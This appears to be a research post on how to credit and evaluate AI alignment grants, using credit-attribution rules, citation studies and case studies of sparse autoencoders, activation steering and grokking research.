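There are two reasons for caution in applying this to alignment. The top firms in the study were Alphabet (which owns Google DeepMind), Meta, Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and IBM, so Anthropic and OpenAI were not among them. Independent researchers also have no university post to give up, so a lab salary may attract them even more strongly. Both studies make it likely that labs hire some of the most productive researchers from any group outside industry, but neither can show how many alignment grantees have been hired this way.

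Miserocchi and colleagues also found that researchers appear less in the public record after top firms hire them. They compared these researchers with others who took tenure-track university jobs. Five years after the move, those at the firms published about 57% less relative to the university group, and about 46% less in AI. They were also 10 percentage points less likely to produce any work that others publicly cited. Some of the drop may appear only because people who hope for such a job publish more than usual beforehand.

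A funder who tracked grantees by their publications could thus see a hired researcher's output shrink and conclude that the person had become less productive. The most influential work seems to be an exception. In the same study, the number of AI papers in the top tenth by citations rose among people who moved to top firms, though *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers* reports that movers' work tended to lose novelty and impact. Alignment teams at labs may publish more freely than their colleagues, but they can also do valuable work that never becomes public. In the 20-person example, the four people hired by labs might look like 5s instead of 10s to outsiders.

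### Rare successes make small samples worse

In the example, the best grantees produced ten times as much as the worst. LTFF's approach, which Zhang and colleagues call hits-based giving, relies on a more extreme pattern, in which a few very large successes make up for many grants that return little. This difference affects what we can learn from a small sample.

Suppose that each grant has a 1% chance of producing 200 units of output and otherwise produces 1. The true average is almost 3. A sample of 23 grants, the number that Sempere evaluated, will contain no big success about 79% of the time, and its average will then be 1. If it contains one big success, its average will be 9.7. No sample of this size can average close to 3, so a donor will almost always conclude that the grants were either a third as good as they really were or more than three times as good.

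The average becomes more accurate as the sample grows, but slowly. With the same odds, LTFF's roughly 820 grants would usually include between 5 and 11 big successes, and the average would fall between 2.2 and 3.7. An average that accurate would be useful, but only if someone had followed up every grant.

Rare successes also make it impossible to use the method of bounds for total output. When each grant is either a success or a failure, one unknown grant out of 23 can change the success rate by at most 4.3 percentage points. But total output has no upper limit, because one of the six unknown grants could have led to a discovery worth more than the other 22 grants combined.

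For the same reason, a success rate is weak evidence of whether a fund like LTFF was worth its money. Sempere's best category doesn't distinguish a grant that slightly beat expectations from one that beat them a hundredfold. He found the success rate disappointing at first, then noted that it might mean LTFF was taking about the right amount of risk. Either could be right, because a fund that fails 70% of the time can be excellent or terrible depending on how large its successes are.

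If an LTFF grantee from 2019 had made a famous discovery, Sempere would probably have heard of it, so his unknown grants are unlikely to include one. With anonymous grants, even a famous success could go uncredited. LTFF paid an anonymous researcher $90,000 in 2021, and if that person has since done celebrated work at a lab, nobody outside the fund can connect it with the grant.

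## How credit moves to a lab after it hires a researcher

Readers may not connect a grant with the work it paid for, even when they know who received the grant. A researcher who joins a lab usually arrives with half-finished papers and ideas for more, and most of the work that follows will carry the lab's name. The lab may therefore get more credit than it earned.

### How the lab's name gets onto the work

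The simplest cause is publication delay. A paper can take most of a year to get from a first result through peer review, which is as long as many personal grants last. If the author takes a job in the meantime, the paper normally lists the new employer as the author's affiliation. Authors can add a footnote about where they did the work, but readers may miss it and databases may omit it.

A researcher who had a good idea while working on a grant will want to keep developing it at a lab, with more computing power and more colleagues. The follow-up papers may cite the original, but they appear under the lab's name.

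If an idea appears in both a LessWrong post and a lab paper, many people will cite the paper because it is easier to find and probably contains more evidence. The lab then gets the citations, even if nobody disputes who had the idea first.

Journalists and database compilers tend to identify people by their current job, which can move credit to a lab even if nobody there behaves badly. A journalist who interviews someone at Anthropic will probably call them an Anthropic researcher, even if the interview is about something they did on a grant three years earlier.

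### One career counted four ways

Suppose an independent researcher does the work for four papers. Two come out before a lab hires the researcher, and the other two come out afterwards under the lab's name. The researcher then writes four more papers at the lab, two of which build on the earlier work.

| Counting rule | Papers credited to the independent period | Papers credited to the lab |
|---|---|---|
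| Where the author did the work | 4 | 4 |
| Affiliation printed on the paper | 2 | 6 |
| Author's current employer | 0 | 8 |
| Where the idea came from | 6 | 2 |

People can credit the independent period with anywhere from none to six of the eight papers without getting any facts wrong.

Counting papers by the researcher's current employer is the easiest method, but it is the hardest to defend because it credits the lab with two papers that came out before it hired the researcher. If the researcher moved to a second lab, that lab would get credit for all eight papers and the first lab would get none.

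Printed affiliations are fixed and easy to look up, but they undercount work done on short grants. If papers take nine months to come out and the researcher works at a steady pace, someone who is independent for three years will publish about three quarters of that work before taking a job, while someone with a one-year grant will publish only a quarter. The delay therefore hides a much larger share of the work of people who were hired quickly, who may well be the most successful grantees.

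Counting by where the author did the work avoids this problem and is the best of the four rules for finding out what a grant produced while it lasted. However, it requires dates that researchers rarely publish.

Counting by where the idea came from is too generous to the independent period, because it gives the lab no credit for two papers that its own staff wrote. The rule also has no natural stopping point. The independent researcher's ideas presumably owed something to a mentor or an earlier paper, so applying the rule strictly might also remove some of the six papers from the independent period's count. People can also disagree about who had an idea first, as they do over sparse autoencoders, a method for picking out the concepts that a model represents internally.

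None of the four counts measures the difference that the grant made.

### Whether prestige changes what people cite

In 1968, the sociologist Robert Merton used the term "Matthew effect" for the tendency to give famous scientists more recognition than unknown ones for equally good work. The effect is difficult to measure because famous scientists may simply do better work.

Azoulay, Stuart and Wang (2012), in *Matthew*, avoided this problem by studying papers that scientists had published before they became more prestigious. They looked at 424 researchers whom the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a large American funder of biomedical research, appointed as investigators between 1984 and 2003. HHMI investigators stay at their own universities but get large research budgets and add HHMI's name to their affiliation. An appointment can't improve a paper that is already in print, so any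 extra citations should come from a change in how readers see its author.

The economists compared the HHMI papers with papers by 2,375 scientists who had won prestigious prizes early in their careers. They tried to match each HHMI paper with one from the same year and journal that had a similar number of authors, the scientist in the same position on the author list, and nearly the same citation record up to the appointment. They found matches for 3,636 papers, about half of those the HHMI investigators had published before their appointments.

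The appointment had only a small effect overall. In the main comparison, papers that were two or more years old gained no extra citations, though a regression gave some sign of a gain for certain older papers. Papers from the year before the appointment received about 24 more citations over the following ten years than the control papers, which averaged 68. That is a 35% increase, enough to move a paper from the 72nd to the 81st percentile.

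The gain was larger where readers had more reason to be unsure about quality. Among these recent papers, it was about twice as large for those in less prestigious journals. It was also larger for papers on new topics, for papers that drew on several fields, and for younger or less eminent scientists. Much independent alignment research fits that description, so a job at a famous lab might attract more attention to a researcher's earlier work than an HHMI appointment does. However, HHMI investigators were already established scientists, and they didn't change employers.

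The extra citations went to papers from before the appointment, so this result is not evidence that labs take credit from independent work. If the same thing happens in alignment, then once a lab hires a researcher, a funder who counts citations will slightly overestimate the quality of the researcher's grant-period papers. Azoulay and colleagues did not test whether a later, better-known version of an idea draws citations away from the original, which is the more worrying possibility for independent researchers.

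They also describe an experiment by Simcoe and Waguespack that tested the effect of names more directly. In proposals for internet standards, "et al." sometimes replaced some of the authors' names, more or less at random. Hiding a prominent author's name reduced downloads more than hiding an obscure author's. So names affect what people choose to read, even among engineers who could judge the proposals themselves.

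### Nobel laureates who had moved on

The Nobel Prize website lists the institution where each laureate worked on the day of the announcement. In *At what institutions did Nobel laureates do their prize-winning work?*, Schlagberger, Bornmann and Bauer (2016) examined how often this differs from where the laureate did the winning research. They studied all 155 people who won the prizes in physics, chemistry and medicine between 1994 and 2014. They identified the key papers from the official reason for each award, biographies and citation databases, and looked up the affiliations printed on those papers.

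Their table classifies the moves of 135 laureates, of whom 63 (47%) received the prize at a different institution from the one where they had done the work. Maximilian von Zedtwitz, in *Nobel Pride*, puts the share at one third. By either estimate, crediting the current employer would be wrong for a large share of laureates.

It also changes which institutions look good. Ten laureates were at Stanford when they won, but fewer than three had done the winning work there. Cambridge was the reverse, with eight laureates who did the work there and fewer than three who were still there for the prize. Bell Labs, the research arm of the American telephone company AT&T, had six and fewer than three. Someone who looked only at employers on the day of the award would conclude that Stanford was an excellent place to do Nobel-winning research and Bell Labs was not. (Bell Labs belonged to a company, so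 companies can lose credit this way too.)

The 47% is probably a little low, because a printed affiliation doesn't always show where someone did the work. A laureate who moved after the experiment but before publication, and then stayed, would count as never having moved. But the figure doesn't apply to alignment. Nobel laureates usually wait many years for the prize, which gives them time to change jobs, whereas alignment is a young field in which people move quickly.

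### Which employer may claim a paper

British universities have argued for years about which university should get credit for a paper when its author changes jobs, because the answer affects their funding. In the Research Excellence Framework (REF), expert panels periodically grade research that universities submit, and the grades help to decide how much public money each university receives. The rules on such papers have differed in each round.

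Under the 2014 rules, set out in REF (2011), universities could submit up to four works for each eligible researcher on their payroll on 31 October 2013, "regardless of where the member of staff was employed" when producing them. A contract for one fifth of full-time hours was enough. According to Wonkhe, a website about British higher education, some universities were accused of giving "star" researchers well-paid part-time contracts to improve their submissions.

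A 2016 review led by the economist Nicholas Stern recommended leaving the credit with the university where the researcher did the work. David Sweeney, then research director at England's university funding council, explained the reasoning in 2017 in *Credit for research outputs should go to the originating institution*. A university could support someone for years and lose all the credit if they left the day before the deadline, which discouraged long-term investment. Researchers with rival offers could also demand more money to stay. James Coe quotes another of Stern's arguments, that the change would help smaller universities whose strong teams had been targets for "poaching".

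Most respondents to the consultation opposed the idea. They thought it would often be hard to establish where a researcher had produced a paper. They also expected researchers to move less and to delay publication on purpose, and they feared that early-career researchers and new departments would suffer. Many objected to changing the rules halfway through a cycle, after universities had made hiring decisions. Sweeney found these points strong but did not think they weakened the case about investment. He gave no figures for the size of any of these effects.

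The REF 2021 compromise let a researcher's old and new universities both claim the same paper in full. The old university could claim it if it had come out while the author still worked there, according to REF 2021's *Decisions on staff and outputs* (2017). Sweeney noted that double counting was already common, since every university with an author on a joint paper received full credit for it. Wonkhe's *Portability within REF remains key to fairness* defends the compromise on the grounds that one university had supported the research and the other was investing in the researcher's future work.

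Under REF 2029, a new employer can no longer claim most papers published before it hired the author. The rules require a "substantive link" (REF 2029, 2025), meaning the university employed an author for at least 12 months, either at the time of publication or when the author did the research, up to two years earlier. As an exception, a new employer can claim books and other long projects if it hires the author within five years of publication. The check uses personnel records, not the affiliation on the paper (University of York, *REF 2029 condensed guidance*).

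Jonathan Piotrowski, REF's head of policy, defends the new rule in *Navigating the complex landscape of portability for REF 2029*. He argues that REF exists to assess institutions, so it should reward those that supported the research rather than those able to recruit its authors afterwards. Researchers still keep their publications on their CVs. Critics reply that the work belongs to the people who did it. Rosa Freedman, a law professor quoted in Times Higher Education's *‘Half in, half out’ approach to REF 2029 outputs ‘not enough’* (2025), stressed that researchers are the ones who write the grant applications, do the fieldwork and produce the papers. Early-career researchers complained that they could no longer use their best papers as "currency" when looking for a job. A university may also claim papers by people it has since made redundant, provided the papers came out while they worked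 there.

The rules give very different results for the researcher with eight papers. In the table, a job at University A stands for the independent period, and University B stands for the lab.

| REF exercise | Papers A may claim | Papers B may claim |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 0 | 8 |
| 2021 | 2 | 8 |
| 2029 | 4 | 6 |

(This assumes that all eight are ordinary articles from the right years, that the two delayed papers come out within two years of the move, and that the researcher stays at B. It also ignores the limits on how many works a university can submit per person.)

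The 2029 approach is the most useful of the three for evaluating alignment grants. It recovers all four papers from the earlier period using only employment and publication dates, and a funder could do the same with grant dates. A two-year window would also catch some papers that a grantee began after joining the lab, so the funder would still have to ask about doubtful cases. The 2021 and 2029 claims total ten for eight papers. This is fine for recognising contributions, but it would exaggerate the total if two funders or employers combined their results.

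Universities that lost credit under the 2014 rule complained, and the rule changed. An independent researcher has no former employer to complain, and a funder that counts the move to a lab as a success may not want to complain either. If donors judged funders only by work done during the grant, funders would have a reason to prefer researchers whom labs were unlikely to hire.

### What the lab may have added

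There is a good case for giving the lab much of the credit. An independent researcher may show that a method works on a small model but lack the computing power to try it on a large one. Colleagues at the lab can find mistakes, rewrite the code and test whether the result holds in other settings. If only one in ten promising ideas survives this testing, identifying it is a large part of the achievement, and the work on the other nine may never be published.

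The HHMI study partly supports this. Azoulay and colleagues also compared papers that HHMI investigators wrote after their appointments with papers by similar prize-winners. When the journals were not matched, the HHMI papers received about 10 more citations, or 12%. Requiring both papers to be from the same journal removed more than a third of that advantage. The economists took this as evidence that the extra money, students and advice had improved the research. This is plausible, but editors may also have favored HHMI investigators, and HHMI may have chosen people who were about to do their best work anyway.

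In *Towards Industrial Convergence*, Houssard (2025) studied about 9,000 AI papers with publicly available code. Teams that combined academics and company researchers had more successful papers and code than other teams. But companies can choose whom they work with, so the mixed teams may have succeeded partly because companies picked strong academics. Houssard also describes a "compute divide", in which academics lack the computing power to develop competitive models. Someone living on a personal grant would usually have even less.

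*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) examined 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences between 2018 and 2022. Gnewuch and Ruas used the acknowledgements to identify who funded each paper.

| Funding named in the paper | Papers | Median citations | Mean citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | 4,801 | 86 | 304 |
| Public or nonprofit only | 25,190 | 44 | 171 |
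| None | 19,820 | 10 | 49 |

The gap in the medians is large, but some of the paper's other figures make company money seem more important than it was. Gnewuch and Ruas report that 12% of company-funded papers had a high citation impact, compared with 4% of those with other funding and 2% of those with none. They appear to have divided each group's h5-index by its number of papers. The index for company-funded papers was 570, meaning that 570 of them had at least 570 citations each, so "high impact" meant at least 570 citations for that group but at least 893 for the much larger group with other funding. They also state that the type of funding explains 13.3% of the variation in citations, but the correlation was 0.133, which corresponds to less than 2%.

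The data can't show that a company's involvement makes a paper more popular. Gnewuch and Ruas suggest that companies produce tools and datasets that many researchers need to cite, such as Meta's machine-learning library PyTorch, and that companies recruit people who already have established citation networks. To the extent that the second explanation is right, the company benefits from a reputation the researcher built elsewhere. The "none" group is also a poor stand-in for independent researchers, since it probably includes papers by company employees who had no outside funder to thank.

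Still, the medians show how much worse the problem could become if evaluators counted citations instead of papers. Suppose that each of the two papers with an independent affiliation receives 10 citations and each of the six with the lab's name receives 86. The independent period's share then falls from 25% of the papers to 4% of the citations if credit follows the printed affiliation, from 50% to 36% if it follows where the author did the work, and from 75% to 68% if it follows where the idea came from.

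How much of that drop is unfair depends on why the lab's papers get more citations. The lab deserves the extra credit if people cite them because it ran the large experiment that made the method usable, but not if they cite them because they recognise its name. Name recognition more likely explains the extra citations for the two papers that were finished before the hire and published afterwards, because the lab had little chance to improve them. The two follow-up papers are harder to judge because they needed both the original idea and the lab's resources, and counting papers cannot divide the credit between the idea and the resources.

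## Sparse autoencoders, activation steering and grokking: who gets the credit

Credit is even harder to divide when several groups have the same idea at about the same time. Three lines of research from 2022 and 2023 illustrate this, all in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what a trained AI model computes internally. In each case, someone did notable work outside the labs and then joined one.

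### Sparse autoencoders

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers called activations. It would be convenient if each neuron stood for one thing, but many neurons respond to several unrelated things. One explanation is superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that tries to recover these combinations, which researchers call features. It rewrites each list of activations x as a sum of a few features, and researchers train it to minimise

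‖x − x̂‖² + α‖c‖₁

where x̂ is the reconstruction, c records how strongly each feature is active, and α sets the balance between the two terms. The first term penalises errors and the second penalises using many features at once. The hope is that each feature will then have a meaning people can read, such as "apostrophe".

Neuroscientists were using the mathematics behind sparse autoencoders in the 1990s. Anthropic researchers set out the superposition explanation in September 2022. Later that year, Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge posted an interim report that used sparse autoencoders to undo superposition. Anthropic was apparently already working on something very similar.

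Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues applied the method to two small open models in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (15 September 2023). They scored features by having one language model describe what a feature responds to and another predict its activity from the description. Their features scored higher than those from older methods, though the advantage shrank in later layers and almost vanished in the last. The features also missed a lot of the information in the activations. When the team replaced one layer's activations with the autoencoder's version, the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose from 25 to 40.

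The table combines the paper's affiliations and acknowledgements with the grants that Zhang and colleagues list.

| Author | Affiliation on the paper | Known support |
|---|---|---|
| Hoagy Cunningham | EleutherAI, MATS | MATS; LTFF ($35,923) |
| Aidan Ewart | EleutherAI, Bristol AI Safety Centre | LTFF ($7,929) |
| Logan Riggs | EleutherAI | LTFF ($40,000 every six months) |
| Robert Huben | None | Open Philanthropy |
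| Lee Sharkey | Apollo Research | None named |

OpenAI also gave the team free use of its models, and the cloud company CoreWeave provided computing power through EleutherAI, an open research group.

An evaluator could easily miss LTFF's part in this. Logan Riggs appears under that name in the paper but as Logan Smith in the grant list, so a search for one name would not find the other. Zhang and colleagues also describe his $40,000 grant in two ways, once as paying for language-model tools to help alignment researchers and once as support for "further pursuing sparse autoencoders". He may have changed topic while LTFF was supporting him, which is easy to do on a personal grant.

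The list also dates all three grants to October 2023, after the paper came out. But Cunningham's grant was partly for drafting a paper on the project by the end of his time at MATS, so the listed date is probably later than the work. Someone who took the dates literally would conclude that none of these grants paid for the paper.

### Anthropic's paper nineteen days later

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) presented Anthropic's version of the method in *Towards Monosemanticity* on 4 October. Anthropic reported in its summary (2023) that the method split a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features. One of the independent team's co-authors described how the two versions differ in *Comparing Anthropic's Dictionary Learning to Ours*.

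| | Independent team | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Authors | 5 | 24 |
| Largest language model studied | 410 million parameters, 24 layers | About 13 million parameters (estimate), 1 layer |
| Text used to train the autoencoder | 10 million tokens | 8 billion tokens |
| Features that stopped responding | Left alone | Reset during training |

The independent researchers studied a much larger language model than Anthropic did, although Anthropic presumably had far more computing power. Anthropic used its resources to train its autoencoder on 800 times as much text.

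The co-author wrote that both teams had followed the lead of a post by Sharkey, Braun and Millidge, but didn't know how directly it had influenced Anthropic. The co-author also believed each team was pleasantly surprised to learn of the other's work, and regarded the two results as a form of replication. This seems right. Nobody could have planned and carried out a project like Anthropic's in 19 days, so being first by that margin deserves little extra credit.

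Linchuan Zhang, who wrote LTFF's entry on Smith, believed that Anthropic later hired some of the independent researchers LTFF had funded for this work. He named nobody, but Anthropic did hire at least one of them, Cunningham, who co-authored research notes from its interpretability team in *Circuits Updates* (2024) and in its January 2025 update.

### A dispute over which paper mattered

In the same entry, Zhang and colleagues counted the work on sparse autoencoders, by both the independents and Anthropic, among the most meaningful advances in AI safety and interpretability in 2023. A senior figure in technical AI safety who read a private draft strongly disagreed with this description and considered Anthropic's work much more valuable. The two papers came out at about the same time, but the senior figure thought only Anthropic's gave other researchers enough evidence to make the method worth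 extending. Zhang found this plausible but "not overwhelmingly convincing", and added that he lacked the expertise to judge. He did not say who the senior figure was or whether they had ties to Anthropic.

The independent paper's results give the objection some support. Its autoencoders lost a lot of information and were trained on much less text. The team also had trouble applying the method to the part of the model that Anthropic studied, where many features never became active.

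But Anthropic's paper was limited too, because it studied a one-layer model and so couldn't show that the method works on deeper ones. The independent paper had some evidence that it does, so the two papers are more convincing together than either is alone. That is a reason to credit both teams, though not necessarily equally.

Other researchers later cited the independent paper. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) cites it alongside Anthropic's, but under Huben's name, because the conference version has a different author order. *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026) cites the earlier version under Cunningham's name. A database that failed to merge the two versions would undercount the paper's citations. These citations are weak evidence against the senior figure's objection, because people who write about a method usually cite all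 the early work on it. The objection is about whether the independent paper would have persuaded anyone on its own, which nobody was able to observe.

### How sparse autoencoders look in 2026

In May 2024, Anthropic applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, one of its commercial models. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, apparently by a member of the independent team, points out that the design was almost identical to the one both teams had used eight months earlier. This supports the independents' claim to have been on the right track, but also the view that the method needed scale, which a lab was much better placed to provide.

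The same commenter criticised the method. They estimated by eye that the label on Anthropic's best-known example, the "Golden Gate Bridge feature", fits less than 10% of the feature's activity. They also doubted that the method can find a particular feature researchers are looking for, which many safety uses would require.

Researchers are still refining sparse autoencoders in 2026 but have become more sceptical of them. *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* cites a 2025 paper arguing that transcoders, a related tool, work better for interpretability. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) cites another paper, co-authored by Sharkey, arguing that sparse autoencoders don't find "canonical units of analysis", which means there may be no single correct list of features to discover.

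Cunningham and colleagues had reported a hint of this in an appendix. As they changed α, accuracy traded off smoothly against sparsity, with no natural stopping point. They took this as some evidence that there is no single correct way to divide up a model's activity, though they wanted many more experiments to confirm it. If the sceptics are right, both 2023 papers deserve less credit than they seemed to when Zhang and the senior figure disagreed over how to share it.

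### Activation steering

Activation steering changes a model's behavior without retraining it. In the simplest version, a researcher runs the model on two contrasting prompts, subtracts one set of activations from the other, and adds the resulting vector to the model's activations while it generates text. If the prompts differ mainly in mood, for example, the mood of the output should change.

In the first half of 2023, Alex Turner and colleagues, who called themselves Team Shard, described two such experiments on LessWrong. In one they controlled a small maze-solving network, and in the other they steered GPT-2-XL, an older OpenAI language model. LTFF's $40,000 grant to Thiergart and MacDiarmid came after these posts. The safety organisation FAR AI administered the money, which let the team work with outside writers. According to Zhang and colleagues, the team received another $30,000 for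 operations in October 2023 through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a nonprofit.

The stated purpose of the $40,000 grant was conference publication. It led to two preprints, but when Zhang wrote the report, he thought neither had appeared in a conference or journal. An evaluator who scored grants against their stated aims would therefore have marked this one as unfinished, even if the ideas were already influential.

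Zhang also worried that better steering could make AI models more profitable and speed up the development of more capable ones, but he guessed that LTFF had still made the right decision. If he was wrong, the technique's success would count against the grant.

Nina Panickssery developed a related method at MATS in summer 2023, under Evan Hubinger. It averages the difference in activations over many pairs of examples, which makes the vector less dependent on the wording of any one prompt. Her paper, *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, won an Outstanding Paper Award at ACL 2024, a leading language technology conference. According to MATS, she then joined Anthropic as a research scientist. MATS describes the paper as a result of its programme.

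Panickssery's case is better evidence for training programmes than for the independent model, because she had a mentor and a cohort of other fellows. MATS features Cunningham's paper on its website as research by its fellows, and LTFF highlights the same paper in its report. Both are entitled to do so, but a donor who added up the two organisations' successes would count the paper twice.

MacDiarmid may also have moved to a lab. In 2025 he co-authored *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* with Cunningham and several senior Anthropic researchers. Labs also write papers with outsiders, so this alone doesn't prove that Anthropic employed him.

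Steering is now a common research tool, partly because it lets researchers test whether something they have found inside a model controls its behaviour. *Comparing Anthropic's Dictionary Learning to Ours* describes both teams doing this with their features. When Anthropic forced a feature for Arabic text to stay active, its model wrote in Arabic. "Golden Gate Claude", a 2024 demonstration in which Anthropic turned up a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, made steering famous. In these cases the vector came from a sparse autoencoder rather than a pair of prompts, so the similarity isn't strong evidence that Anthropic got the idea from Team Shard.

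### Grokking

OpenAI researchers discovered grokking, in which a small model memorises its training examples and then, much later, suddenly learns to handle new ones. Neel Nanda worked out how this happens in one simple case. His first write-up, *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*, calls the work an independent research project. The full paper followed in January 2023.

In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a tiny model to add numbers as if on a clock with 113 hours. They showed it 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. It soon got all of those right but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the data, it got almost everything right.

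The model had learned to turn each number into a position on a circle and to add numbers by combining rotations. It did this at five different frequencies, using identities such as

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

where a and b are the numbers to add and w is the frequency. When the researchers removed the five frequencies, the model did no better than chance. Removing the other 95% of frequencies slightly improved its performance. They could then measure how much of this method the model had learned at each stage of training. The method had formed gradually, well before the model's answers improved. The sudden improvement came at the end, as the model discarded what it had memorised.

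Lawrence Chan, a co-author, mentions in *Evaluations (of new AI Safety researchers) can be noisy* that arXiv, the main preprint server for AI research, rejected the work twice. An updated version then earned a spotlight at ICLR. Formatting was probably the main problem, since the early version read like a blog post. If so, the rejections are evidence that outsiders may not know the conventions of academic publishing, but little evidence about whether experts could recognise good independent research.

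Nanda was independent when he did the research, but he was not an unknown. He writes in *About Me* that he had interned at DeepMind and two research institutes, then worked at Anthropic under the interpretability researcher Chris Olah. When he recorded an interview for the podcast AXRP (2023), he was still independent but about to join DeepMind. Robert Wiblin reports that Nanda expected to be an ordinary researcher there but took over the interpretability team when its leader stepped down. Nanda attributes his success mostly to luck.

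Two of Nanda's four co-authors, Tom Lieberum and Jess Smith, were also independent, and the other two were at the University of California, Berkeley. Nanda did most of the research, but Lieberum built the first minimal version of the experiment and noticed the repeating patterns inside the model. Chan did much of the writing and tested the results on other small models. Crediting the paper to "Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind" leaves out four people and names the wrong employer.

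The paper thanks a residency for a good research environment but doesn't mention a funder, personal grant or stipend. It is therefore good evidence that someone can do excellent work without an employer, though it doesn't show much about what grants achieve.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of mechanistic interpretability, treats grokking as the most complete demonstration that researchers can track a mechanism forming inside a model before its behaviour changes. Later work on why the general method displaces memorised answers correctly predicted new effects, including "ungrokking", so the result has held up well, but it is narrow. Nanda and colleagues had to do much of the analysis by hand, their measurements apply only to this kind of task, and they could not predict when a model would suddenly improve.

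Nanda is proud of the paper but thinks people often overrate it. In his review of its impact, he wrote that it was valuable mainly for proving that researchers can reverse-engineer a trained model at all. He guessed that academic publication accounted for less than half of the paper's benefit in attracting people to the field, and that attention on Twitter did much more to make people aware of it. If this is typical, LTFF's grant to turn the steering posts into academic papers may have added less than the popularity of the ideas suggests.

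### Independents also borrow from labs

Labs gained credit and staff from these projects, but independent researchers owed a lot to labs too. Nanda and colleagues drew heavily on techniques from two papers he had helped write at Anthropic, and he thanked its interpretability team for mentorship "without which this investigation would never have happened". Cunningham's team started from Anthropic's account of superposition and used OpenAI's method for scoring features. If the independent period deserves credit for a researcher's later work at a lab, Anthropic deserves some for what Nanda did after leaving.

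We can also infer less about hiring from these careers than it seems. Anthropic hired Cunningham after he published work very close to its own, and Panickssery after she worked with a mentor close to the lab's research. Their papers very likely helped, but the lab was expanding quickly and might have hired them anyway. Anthropic (2024) reported that its interpretability team had hired 10 people during 2023 and had grown to 17. DeepMind already knew Nanda from his internship. His independent work probably improved his chances and reputation, but he had been able to get a lab job without it.

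These projects also needed unusually little compute. One of Cunningham's training runs took less than an hour on a single graphics processor, and Nanda's model was small enough to study in a free online notebook. The cases are decent evidence that people can do good interpretability research without a lab's resources, but weaker evidence about alignment research that requires access to the largest models.

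### Why three successes don't give a success rate

We know about these three cases because they succeeded. Because of this survivorship bias, we would find three successes out of three whether the true success rate was 1% or 50%. To estimate the rate, we would have to choose a group of grants before knowing their outcomes and then follow up on all of them.

Even then, the answer would depend on what we counted. LTFF's public list has 19 grants for October 2023. Three went to people who wrote the sparse autoencoder paper, and one supported Team Shard. If those four are the only successes, the rate is 4 out of 19, or 21%. Counting projects instead of grants gives 2 out of 16, or 12.5%, because the three sparse autoencoder grants count as one project and two other grants were for a single study. The rest of the list includes a master's thesis, tools for alignment researchers and a plan for an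 industrial conglomerate, and some of those projects may have succeeded without becoming well known.

Neither figure is an estimate for LTFF as a whole, because we already know that October 2023 contained famous grants. Dividing three by the 468 grants covered in the reports by Bergal and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues would be no better, because Nanda's project has no known LTFF grant behind it, many of the 468 grants weren't for alignment research, and nobody has checked how many other successes there were. Zhang and colleagues also warn that the grants they highlight are probably unlike their average grant, and certainly unlike the ones they would make with a little more money.

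Even an accurate success rate for 2023 might not apply to later grants. After that year's advances, LTFF raised its bar for funding mechanistic interpretability, partly because other funders and employers had become more interested in it. LTFF's own grantees had helped create that interest. A donor who funded more of the same work because of these successes would be entering a field where LTFF already thought its own money was less needed.

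## Dividing credit when several parties contributed

MATS and LTFF both present Cunningham's sparse autoencoder paper as one of their successes, and both may be right, since the paper might not exist if either had turned him down. If he makes a major discovery at Anthropic, the lab, LTFF and MATS could all truthfully say that it would not have happened without them.

### Several claims, all true

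*Deep Ignorance* (2025), a paper on filtering training data to make openly released language models safer, credits many helpers. Computing power that CoreWeave donated to EleutherAI "enabled" the team to develop its filters, and a British computing cluster did the same for another set of experiments. Kyle O'Brien, one of the researchers, received some financial support from ERA, a training programme in Cambridge.

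ERA's *Alumni outcomes* quotes a former fellow as saying that the programme had "a big counterfactual impact" on the paper and on how the team publicised it. The fellow adds that advice from people at ERA made the team focus on reaching frontier companies. A donor who reads only the first sentence may not notice that this is a smaller claim than having made the research possible.

Double counting can hide a loss. Joey (2018), in *Triple counting impact in EA*, imagines four charities that each spend $500 to win over the same donor, who then gives $1,000. Each charity reports that it raised $2 for every $1 it spent, but together they spent $2,000 to raise $1,000. The same could happen if a fund, a training programme and a lab each compared its own costs with a researcher's entire output.

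*The counterfactual impact of agents acting in concert* defends the individual claims. If three parties were all necessary for a $1 million donation, each made a difference of $1 million, and so did all three together. These figures answer different questions about what would have happened, so the mistake is adding them up. This seems right, but donors do add them up, or at least compare each claim with only one organisation's costs.

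### How often programmes overlap

The best data on overlap come from Christopher Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, which covers 647 people who had taken part in at least one of nine fellowships in AI safety and governance. Clay collected the data in the summer of 2025 and had posted the results by February 2026. (*Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, an audit of 17 training programmes, dates his post to January 2024, apparently by mistake.)

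| Fellowship | People | Did another fellowship | Did one before | Did one after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All nine | 647 | 21.5% | 12.4% | 11.1% |
| MATS | 218 | 20.6% | 15.1% | 6.9% |
| ERA | 84 | 29.8% | 9.5% | 20.2% |
| Talos Network | 62 | 32.3% | 17.7% | 19.4% |

The 21.5% is 139 people, so if every fellowship claimed credit for everyone who took part in it, there would be at least 786 claims for 647 careers.

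The true overlap is probably higher, because Clay relied on LinkedIn profiles. He thought these covered between a third and a half of all alumni, and people often leave less prestigious fellowships off them. The table also has some apparent inconsistencies. The full version has nine rows that add up to 665 people, perhaps because some people appear twice. Clay also counts nine people who went directly between GovAI and IAPS, two governance fellowships, but only four IAPS alumni who did any other fellowship.

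Clay didn't count personal grants, which would add more claims. In MATS's 2025 survey, 49 of the 106 respondents from its fourth programme onwards reported other funding after MATS. The rate among all alumni may be lower, but a second funder seems to be common among the successes that organisations advertise.

### Leave-one-out and Shapley values

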